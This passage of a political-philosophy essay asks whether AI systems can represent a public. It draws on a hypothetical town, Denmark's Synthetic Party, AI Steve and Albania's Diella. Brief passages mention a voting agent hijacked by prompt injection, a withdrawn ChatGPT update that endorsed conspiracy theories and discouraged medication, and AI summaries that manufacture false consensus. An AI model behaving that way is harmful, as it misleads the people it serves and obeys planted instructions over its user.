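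Salkin says that this is not authorisation. By treating the speaker as a representative, the audience gives them influence over how the group fares, whether or not the group has agreed. She argues that this influence gives informal representatives duties. Some concern their relations with the group, such as consulting its members and listening to their criticism. Others concern the purpose of speaking for the group, which for an oppressed group is to reduce the injustice it suffers.

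A chatbot can easily end up in this role. If a journalist asks one what wheelchair users think of the plan and prints the answer as their view, the newspaper's readers will take the chatbot as representing wheelchair users. The developer may never find out. A program that cannot consult anybody cannot carry out Salkin's duties, so people have to. The developer and the council are obvious candidates, but the journalist is also partly responsible, because she gave the chatbot the role and had the ten residents' telephone numbers.

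### Who answers for the machine

These considerations lead to an argument that an AI cannot be a political representative at all:

1. A political representative must be open to sanction by the people represented and able to answer to them for what it says and does.
2. An AI is not open to sanction, because it has no office, income or reputation that it would suffer from losing.
3. An AI cannot answer for its statements either. It can generate an explanation, but it cannot take responsibility for a mistake or owe anyone a remedy.
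4. Therefore an AI is not a representative.
5. Somebody chose to deploy it, wrote its instructions and can be made to answer for both.
6. Therefore the real representative is whoever runs it.

The claim about sanctions is weaker than it looks. Voting out a councillor may hurt her, but it benefits the town mainly by removing her from office, and residents could likewise remove a bad system by switching it off. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge also doubts that accountability should rest mainly on punishment, which often fails. She describes a selection model, in which people choose representatives who already want what they want and rely little on sanctions. Representatives are then held accountable mostly by explaining their actions. At best, they and their constituents question each other to find out whether they still agree.

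An AI could answer questions from all 100 residents every evening, which no councillor would do. But people choosing a representative need to know a candidate's aims, and nobody can yet reliably infer a model's aims from its parameters or its conversation. A model's explanation of an output may also fail to describe what produced it. A councillor's explanation can be false too, but neighbours can check it against her past, her voting record and what her colleagues say, and she can be made to resign if she is caught lying.

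A representative does not have to be human. A company feels no shame, but it can act for thousands of pension savers because the law gives it assets to lose and directors who must answer questions. Legislators could in principle create similar arrangements for an AI. Until they do, the claim that an AI cannot answer for its statements is the sounder half of the argument against AI representatives, though it depends more on missing institutions than on the nature of machines.

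The argument's final step goes too far. A software firm that runs the town's system is responsible for its errors, but responsibility for a statement does not confer the right to make it on the town's behalf. If nobody authorised the firm, it is making a claim about the town, not representing it. There may also be several candidates for the role, since the developer trained the model, a contractor wrote its instructions and the council published the output, and each can blame the others. The argument supports a more modest requirement, that a named person or body with its own authority must adopt whatever the AI says as its own statement.

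One reply is that authority can be granted afterwards. In ordinary law, someone can ratify a contract that another person made in their name without permission. Similarly, if the residents vote for a statement that a machine drafted, the statement becomes theirs, even though the machine had no standing to speak for them. Rousseau's legislator likewise drafts laws without the authority to enact them. Later approval seems sufficient for texts that have no effect until a vote. It works less well when the AI has already negotiated with a bus company that changed its timetable as a result, because rejecting the deal would now have consequences that the residents never chose.

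Ratification also covers only the statement people voted on, not the system's next one. If 60 of 100 residents approve a statement, the council can call it the result of a vote, but the other 40 have not endorsed it.

The other reply is to give each person control over their own model, as in the augmented democracy that Gudiño-Rosero studies. Parties offer voters bundles of policies, whereas a personal agent would let each citizen take a separate position on each proposal. Ana would authorise her agent, correct it when it misstated her view, and withdraw it if it kept misstating it. That is a closer relationship than she has with any councillor, and it meets most of the accountability argument because she answers for her agent.

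How much control Ana has depends on how many of her agent's mistakes she notices. Suppose the agent votes on 200 proposals a year and gets 5% of them wrong. If she reviews 20 votes chosen at random, she will find on average one of the ten mistakes. The agent could help by showing her the votes it is least sure of, and by holding each vote open for a few days so that she can correct it before it is counted. The agent must also follow only her instructions. Her consent would not cover an agent that someone had hijacked by prompt injection.

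Ana's consent to her own agent does not authorise the collective result. A hundred properly authorised agents still need a rule for combining their votes, and residents can each approve their own agent without approving that rule. Ana's control over her agent therefore justifies saying "Ana supports the closure", but saying "the town supports the closure" also requires the town to have adopted the rule.

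### Two candidates and a minister

Denmark's Synthetic Party claimed to represent people who had not authorised any party to speak for them. The artists' collective Computer Lars and the MindFuture Foundation founded it in 2022, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. According to Chloe Xiang's *This Danish Political Party Is Led by an AI*, published in Vice that October, the founders drew its programme from the policies of Danish fringe parties since 1970 and meant the party to represent the roughly 20% of Danes who do not vote. Its policies included a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than double the average wage.

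The manifestos were weak evidence of what non-voters wanted, because fringe parties wrote them and people who stay at home on election day need not agree with those parties. In Saward's terms, the object was a neglected public with unusual ideas, and the referent was a large group of people with many different reasons for not voting. Their silence could not count as acceptance. The available test was whether the party could collect the roughly 20,000 citizen signatures it needed to get on the ballot, and Xiang reported that it had 11. It did not qualify for the general election that November.

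Nobody outside the project authorised the chatbot Leader Lars, and only its makers could remove it. This did no obvious harm in an artwork about people whom parliament does not hear. A human member would have had to take any seat the party won, and would have been free to ignore the chatbot.

"AI Steve" was on the ballot in Brighton Pavilion at the British general election of July 2024. The person behind the name was Steve Endacott, a businessman and the chairman of Neural Voice, the company that supplied the technology. Voters could talk to an AI version of him at any hour and suggest policies, which local volunteers called validators would judge. Vittoria Elliott reported in Wired's *There's an AI Candidate Running for Parliament in the UK* that Endacott planned to attend parliament himself and vote as he was directed.

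Authority was clearer in this arrangement, since the electors could choose Endacott or refuse him. He received 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total. Had he won, he would have held the mandate, and his promise to obey the validators would have had no legal force. British voters can unseat a member of parliament between elections through a recall petition, but only after events such as a prison sentence or a long suspension from the House of Commons, so they could not have recalled him for ignoring the AI. Nor could they have dismissed the AI and kept him as their representative. Endacott could have switched it off the day after the election.

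Albania went further and gave an AI a government title. In September 2025, *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama had named a virtual minister called Diella to oversee all public procurement, where corruption is a particular risk. The state's information society agency had built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Diella's role was to act for the Albanian public, and although Rama did not present it as the public's voice, acting for people requires authority at least as much as speaking for them does.

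The wording of the legal documents is more cautious than Diella's title. President Bajram Begaj signed the decrees for the new cabinet shortly before parliament's confidence vote, and the opposition called the part about Diella unconstitutional, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*. The Albanian Government's list of the cabinet has no separate entry for Diella, but records that Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. The ministers on the list swore an oath with a hand on the constitution.

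Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant provisions, and on 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, the court found that the members lacked standing to bring this kind of dispute, that the provisions had no independent constitutional effect for it to review, and that the case did not concern a particular office-holder whose eligibility or appointment it could examine. It also held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, responsibility or accountability. The full decision followed on 9 November, and Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) concluded in its headline that no new ministry had been created.

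The government won, largely because the decrees give Diella no powers of its own, so they remain in force but hardly create an AI minister. Legal authority belongs to Rama, who got it from parliament and can lose it there or at an election. He can presumably withdraw Diella whenever he likes. Voters who trust the prime minister but distrust the software cannot remove only the software. Neither can a company that thinks it lost a contract because of Diella, and its complaint has to be about a human official.

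The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, has asked an administrative court to suspend the "minister" until there is a final ruling. According to the Tirana Times, she told reporters that her contract allowed her image to be used only for a digital assistant on a government website. Her complaint concerns her own consent rather than the public's, but it rests on the same principle that agreeing to one role does not authorise another.

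*Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA*, an EFE report published by ABC Color in September 2026, says that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig public tenders. The allegations do not show that Diella mishandled a contract, but they do show why a machine that cannot take bribes is not enough to make procurement honest, since the people who build and instruct it can still take them.

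The following week, Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Diella's purpose was to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). By November, in remarks quoted in Gazeta Telegraf's *Rama*, he was describing Diella as transformed into a servant that takes on part of the administration's work. "Servant" is much closer than "minister" to the position the court described, because a servant needs instructions and a supervisor.

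## The case against a single synthesized voice

Suppose the town has settled the question of authority. Its residents voted to let an AI system publish a yearly statement on their behalf, and a named councillor answers for it. The first statement reads "The town wants its main street closed to cars during the school run." One argument against this practice applies no matter who authorised it:

1. On an open question, a public has no will independent of the procedure that expresses it.
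2. A single statement of that will therefore reflects the choices of whoever designed the procedure.
3. Audiences take the statement as a fact about the public.
4. People adjust their own views towards what they believe others think.
5. So the statement partly creates the opinion that it claims to report.

The idea that a public has no independent will comes from Manin and Rosanvallon, but it holds only where people's views are consistent with several results. The street is such a case because the residents' rankings of a closure, a toll and an open street form a cycle.

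An honest system's output has to change when opinion changes, but its designers still decide what kind of statement it looks for. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the Habermas Machine writes consensus statements because its designers asked for them, and that a different prompt could make it describe where a group disagrees. Depending on the prompt, the same opinions could therefore make a town look united or divided.

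### Do people believe the voice and follow it?

The claims about audiences are empirical, and the evidence for them is thin. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 participants looked at mock search results on four public issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to the summary's stance than those who saw none. The researchers assigned the summaries at random, so the summaries probably caused the difference. But the summaries covered the issues themselves, for instance by stressing health harms or benefits, rather than public opinion about them. Readers may follow such a summary because it gives reasons, so the finding may not apply to a statement like "the town wants the street closed", which gives no reasons.

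In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Conformity could explain this, but good arguments could explain it equally well.

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result as legitimate. Suppose 58 residents vote to close a street during the school run and 42 vote to keep it open. If the council announces that the closure won by 58 votes to 42, the losers know that they lost this time. If it announces that "the town wants the closure", it speaks as if they weren't part of the town, and they may wonder why they should accept its decisions.

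Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether losers accept a result more readily when they can hear from the people behind it. They divided 181 American online workers into four groups. An AI interviewed two of the groups by voice for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. One interviewed group and one group that was not interviewed also used an interactive display.

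Everyone voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants. The display then showed a map of interviewees, arranged by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Users had to explore three of them: a likely opponent, a likely supporter and someone in between. They could hear parts of the interviews in the interviewees' own voices. Finally, everyone saw a result, which the researchers had arranged to always go against them. The researchers had also picked the people on each map so that their average predicted support matched that result.

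The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It had smaller and less certain effects on willingness to comply (0.34) and on the sense that one's input mattered (0.29). These figures describe people who had not given an interview. Among those who had, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. That would limit the display's value in a real consultation, where the losers will usually have contributed something.

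Some participants who saw only the system's result called the process a black box, and one suspected that it was "rigged". But people who used the display trusted a staged result more, and the researchers had selected the sample behind it to fit. A council could use the same display to win acceptance for a false count. People may believe a voice more readily when it comes with human detail, whether or not that detail is representative.

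The study found no clear effect of the display on support for the policies themselves (0.10 standard deviations, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.28). This doesn't refute the claim that people follow the majority. All four groups learned that the decision had gone against them, so comparing the groups cannot isolate the effect of that news. The experiment shows that hearing from other people works better than a bare result, but no group read a single synthesized statement, and a well-written one might also work better than a bare result.

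How far a voice creates the opinion it reports depends on how closely people follow it and how wrong it is. Suppose 40% of residents would support a closure if they knew nothing of each other's views, and that each year the system overstates current support by 20 points. If actual support is a weighted average of that 40% and the latest report, with a weight of w on the report, it settles at this percentage:

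40 + 20w / (1 − w)

Support settles at about 42% when w is 0.1, and the distortion hardly matters. When w is 0.5, support settles at 60% and the system reports 80%.

In this model, an accurate system would cause no distortion, however closely people followed it. But a sentence such as "the town wants the street closed" does not state how many residents want that, and many readers would guess well above 40%. With a poll that gives the figure, readers do not have to guess.

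The argument's conclusion is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effect is. Changing opinion is also not objectionable in itself, since speeches and public meetings do it too, and for Manin that is part of their purpose. It becomes objectionable when a system changes opinion while its operator claims only to report it, because the operator can then cite the changed opinion as proof that the original report was right.

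### Compasses, mirrors and binding decisions

Revel and Pénigaud accept that any picture of the public's will is partly constructed, and ask how citizens can safely use one. They liken a synthesis that guides without binding to a compass, and contrast it with a geodetic marker, a fixed reference point for surveyors.

They set two criteria for a good picture. Under the mirror criterion, citizens must be able to recognise themselves in it, because a public needs to see itself in order to govern itself. Under the reflective criterion, people should consider their own wishes alongside other people's conflicting values. In their classification, ordinary polls, Polis and generative social choice meet only the mirror criterion, while deliberative polls and the Habermas Machine meet both. The 42 residents who voted for an open street would struggle to recognise themselves in "the town wants the closure",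 but could do so in a report that described both sides.

Revel and Pénigaud's case against binding use starts from *Franchise*, a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer called Multivac interviews one voter and then decides who will run the country. They argue that even if voting is imperfect, a machine that captures people's preferences in more detail should not replace it, because consent requires people to understand the rules. When each person has one vote, everyone can see that they count equally and that everyone else sees this too. Nobody can check in the same way that a language model gave every resident's comments equal weight. People also need someone to hold responsible for the result.

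Revel and Pénigaud also warn about deference. If citizens came to regard a system as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to reject its judgement, and they would in effect let it decide unconditionally. Revel and Pénigaud hold that democracy depends on a gap between the people and whoever represents them. A leader who claims to embody the people perfectly can tell opponents that they are resisting their own will. They therefore worry more about a representation that people believe matches the public's will than about one that fails to match it.

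The point about understanding the rules may weaken over time. A town could require a simple published counting rule, and many voters already accept electoral systems they could not explain in detail. The warning about deference is stronger, because better technology makes the problem worse by producing systems that are right more often and therefore harder to argue with.

Revel and Pénigaud's own proposal has a related weakness. They would build "AI Reflectors", which discuss a question with each person, offering facts and opposing arguments. The Reflectors then summarise everyone's considered views, including the remaining disagreements. The summary would gain legitimacy only if people, after thinking about it, accepted it as their own. But the design may leave out the table of predicted preferences that the Habermas Machine uses, and Revel and Pénigaud concede that this makes the result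 harder to interpret. They also describe Reflectors as free of framing by organisers, although somebody still has to write the model's instructions. A summary that nobody can check may mislead people even if it isn't binding.

### What a single statement can leave out

If 56 of 100 residents support a new parking plan but most of the ten wheelchair users among them do not, the summary "Residents support the new parking plan" is true but leaves out most of the wheelchair users. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found a small but consistent tendency to represent minority views less well across 18 models. The researchers gave each model 1,000 Americans' opinions to summarise, and used another model, trained on human ratings, to score from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each person. On a question about tariffs, people who thought they held a minority view scored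 up to 0.08 lower than everyone else, while groups chosen at random differed by 0.001 to 0.002. An average gap of 0.08 could mean that the summaries represented all these people slightly less well, or that they left a few out altogether.

The researchers also used software to find people whose reasons were unusual, and most models' summaries scored lower on average for them too. These people barely overlapped with those who felt outnumbered, many of whom had written fairly common opinions. Organisers who want to find overlooked residents therefore need to look for both groups.

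A synthesis can also come too early for a minority. In 1990 the philosopher Nancy Fraser used the term "subaltern counterpublics" for the separate settings where members of disadvantaged groups talk among themselves and work out what their interests are. Her example was American feminism, whose journals, bookshops and meetings spread terms such as "sexual harassment" for experiences that the wider public had rarely discussed. A system that looked for wording most people already endorsed would have missed such a term. In the town, wheelchair users who met separately might discover that they had all stopped going to the pharmacy alone. If a system combined their comments with everyone else's before they met, it would leave this out, because none of them had thought it worth mentioning to the council.

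False consensus is a different problem, because it can affect everyone. Suppose the system writes "Residents want a street that works for everybody" and 90 residents endorse it. Those who want to close the street, charge a toll or keep it open could each read the sentence as describing their own plan. If the council then closes the street and cites the 90 endorsements, the endorsers who wanted a toll or an open street will be on record as supporting the closure.

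In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) describes how training can encourage this. Models learn to use restrained language, acknowledge every perspective and recommend compromise, so one moderate answer can hide groups of people with incompatible values. Supporters of AI in public deliberation share the concern, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for research on representing diverse perspectives "without collapsing them into false consensus". The council could check for false consensus by asking everyone who endorsed the statement which plan they thought it supported.

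Whoever writes the system's instructions also has a great deal of control over the voice. An official could tell the model to "focus on practical improvements", and objections to the whole scheme might disappear without anyone deleting a comment. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) argues that developers have similar power on a much larger scale, because they decide which views a model repeats and which it suppresses. Consulting the public doesn't necessarily change this. The paper reports that after about 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution for Claude, Anthropic carried only one of the principles they had voted for into its later models.

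Some models will also present only a limited range of views. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. These models might still accurately report the opinion of a resident who held such a view, since summarising an opinion is a different task from defending it. Revel and Pénigaud call for research on whether political biases carry over into summaries.

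### Parties, polls and newspapers

Defenders of a synthesized voice can reply that no public has ever spoken without distortion. Parties combine many policies into one package, newspapers choose whom to quote, and pollsters choose the questions. Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge much of this, citing sociologists who object that pollsters help shape opinion by deciding which issues are worth asking about. In citizens' assemblies, typically only 8% to 13% of people invited agree to take part, and the organisers choose the experts and set the priorities. A model that read comments from every resident might well distort their views less than any of these.

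That may be true in each comparison, but parties and newspapers have rivals who challenge their claims about the public, and comparing two polls with different wording can reveal faults in both. An official synthesized voice has no rival unless somebody creates one. The argument is therefore stronger against having only one voice than against having a machine write it.

A council can make one decision without attributing one opinion to everybody. "The council will close the street for the school run, after a vote of 58 to 42" gives officials a clear instruction and accurately describes the residents as divided. Some decisions do need a single answer. The street is either open or closed at 8:30 on a school day, and a town needs one position when it negotiates with its regional government.

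A common statement can also reveal agreement that people didn't know they had. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) is about what people think others believe, which can be quite different from what those others actually believe. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" when most members of a group privately hold a view that they wrongly think is rare. Suppose 70 residents would accept a school-run closure, but each thinks only 30 would. Nobody proposes it until the council publishes the real figure.

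This is the best argument for a common statement. People act differently once they learn what others think, so an accurate statement can correct their beliefs, but a false one is dangerous for the same reason. In this example, though, residents learn what others think mainly from the number 70, and a statement without it would leave them guessing.

Neuman makes a more ambitious case for a single machine voice. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race, sex or talents. Real people cannot forget who they are, but a language model has no class or childhood to forget. It has also learned from the arguments of many kinds of people, so its judgements might approximate what Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". Neuman offers this as a hypothesis, and accepts that a model may instead average its training text or repeat the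 outlook of dominant institutions. Even if the hypothesis is correct, the model would be a fair adviser on what the town should do, but the council could not learn from it what these 100 residents want.

### Three forms of pluralism in AI models

Developers can also try to make a model represent disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three ways to do this, called Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, which is much like the town's question.

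A model with Overton pluralism, named after the range of views that a society finds acceptable (the Overton window), presents all the reasonable answers to a question. In the town, the model would set out the cases for a closure, a toll and an open street. A reader could not tell from this whether 40 residents hold a view or only four. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. A neutral tone is not good evidence that a model covers many views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study by Poole-Dayan and co-authors in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

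Even when several models contribute answers, a single model may write the final text. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system that consulted several models, each specialised in a particular community, but needed another model to merge their answers.

A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, the user asks it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and it has to do so consistently. The council would get a fuller account of one view but lose the overview, since it would hear only the perspectives it thought to request. A model can also respond to a group's name with a stereotype, so a change in its answer does not show that it represents the group's members.

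A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in the population do. If it were asked repeatedly for the town's first choice, its answer would be "closure" 40% of the time, "open street" 35% and "toll" 25%. But a resident who asks once hears only one view. The model also has to repeat mistaken or hateful opinions as often as people express them. Even if it matches the overall figures, it can misrepresent particular groups, because opposite errors about different groups can cancel out, as they can in simulated publics.

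Training can move a model from one form of pluralism towards another. The thesis *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* reports that the usual training to follow instructions makes models worse at adopting different perspectives and at matching human distributions. Its remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains models on more than 40 datasets to reproduce many different patterns of answers, and improves several forms of pluralism without making the models worse at following instructions. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, see ordinary training more favourably, finding that trained models give longer answers that combine points the original model would have spread over several responses. Both accounts can be true, because a longer answer may contain more views and still omit how common each one is.

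The council could combine the forms by asking a model to make the case for each option, then adding the number of people who supported it in a real ballot. It would be harder to check whether the result included the range of views among the wheelchair users. Wu and Bodhwani identified 29 papers that tied a form of pluralism to a defined human population, but none tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup.

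### Remedies

Reporting the full distribution is the easiest remedy, and the council should probably start there. If it publishes the 40, 35 and 25 first choices together with the rankings, residents can see how large each majority is and that no option beats both of the others. This reduces the risk of feedback, but the figures still depend on which options the council put on the ballot, and they don't show why residents ranked the options as they did.

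Attached dissents can supply the reasons. Courts often publish dissenting opinions with the majority judgment, and the town could do the same if the dissenters write or approve their own text. Otherwise, the model that drafted the main statement also words the dissents from it. The council would need a rule for who may attach a dissent. Requiring 25 supporters, the threshold for a proportional slate of four, would exclude the ten wheelchair users. A lower threshold would include them but make the document longer.

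Competing syntheses deal more directly with who controls the voice. The council could give the same comments to a drivers' association, a disability group and a local newspaper, and let each instruct its own model. Residents could then compare the results. Agreement among them would be reassuring, though less so if the models were similar. Peter and Devlin go further by proposing that communities help shape the models themselves for particular uses. Both approaches favour groups with time and money, and readers may choose the version they already agree with.

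The council could also publish its methods, including the model, the instructions and the comments with names removed. Other people could then rerun the process with slightly different instructions. If 19 of 20 reasonable versions produced "the town wants the closure", the designers' choices would matter little. If only eight did, the council should not present it as the town's view. But in a town of 100, neighbours might recognise each other from their comments, so some of the checking might have to be done privately.

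A right of correction helps after publication. Fulay and colleagues' display had a control labelled "Disagree with prediction?", which let people change where the model had placed them. That protects individuals, but some errors become visible only when many people report them. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting reports from the people a particular AI system affects, looking for patterns, and acting on them. The United States already monitors vaccine side effects in a similar way, but Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

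Informal complaints sometimes work. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after release, following public complaints that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected many users and produced examples that spread easily on social media. A misleading sentence about ten wheelchair users would probably attract much less attention.

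The council should therefore compare the number of corrections with the size of the group they come from. Ten people sending corrections are only a tenth of the town, but they could include every wheelchair user in it. When the council accepts a correction, it should publish it as prominently as the original statement, so that people who changed their minds because of the mistake can reconsider.
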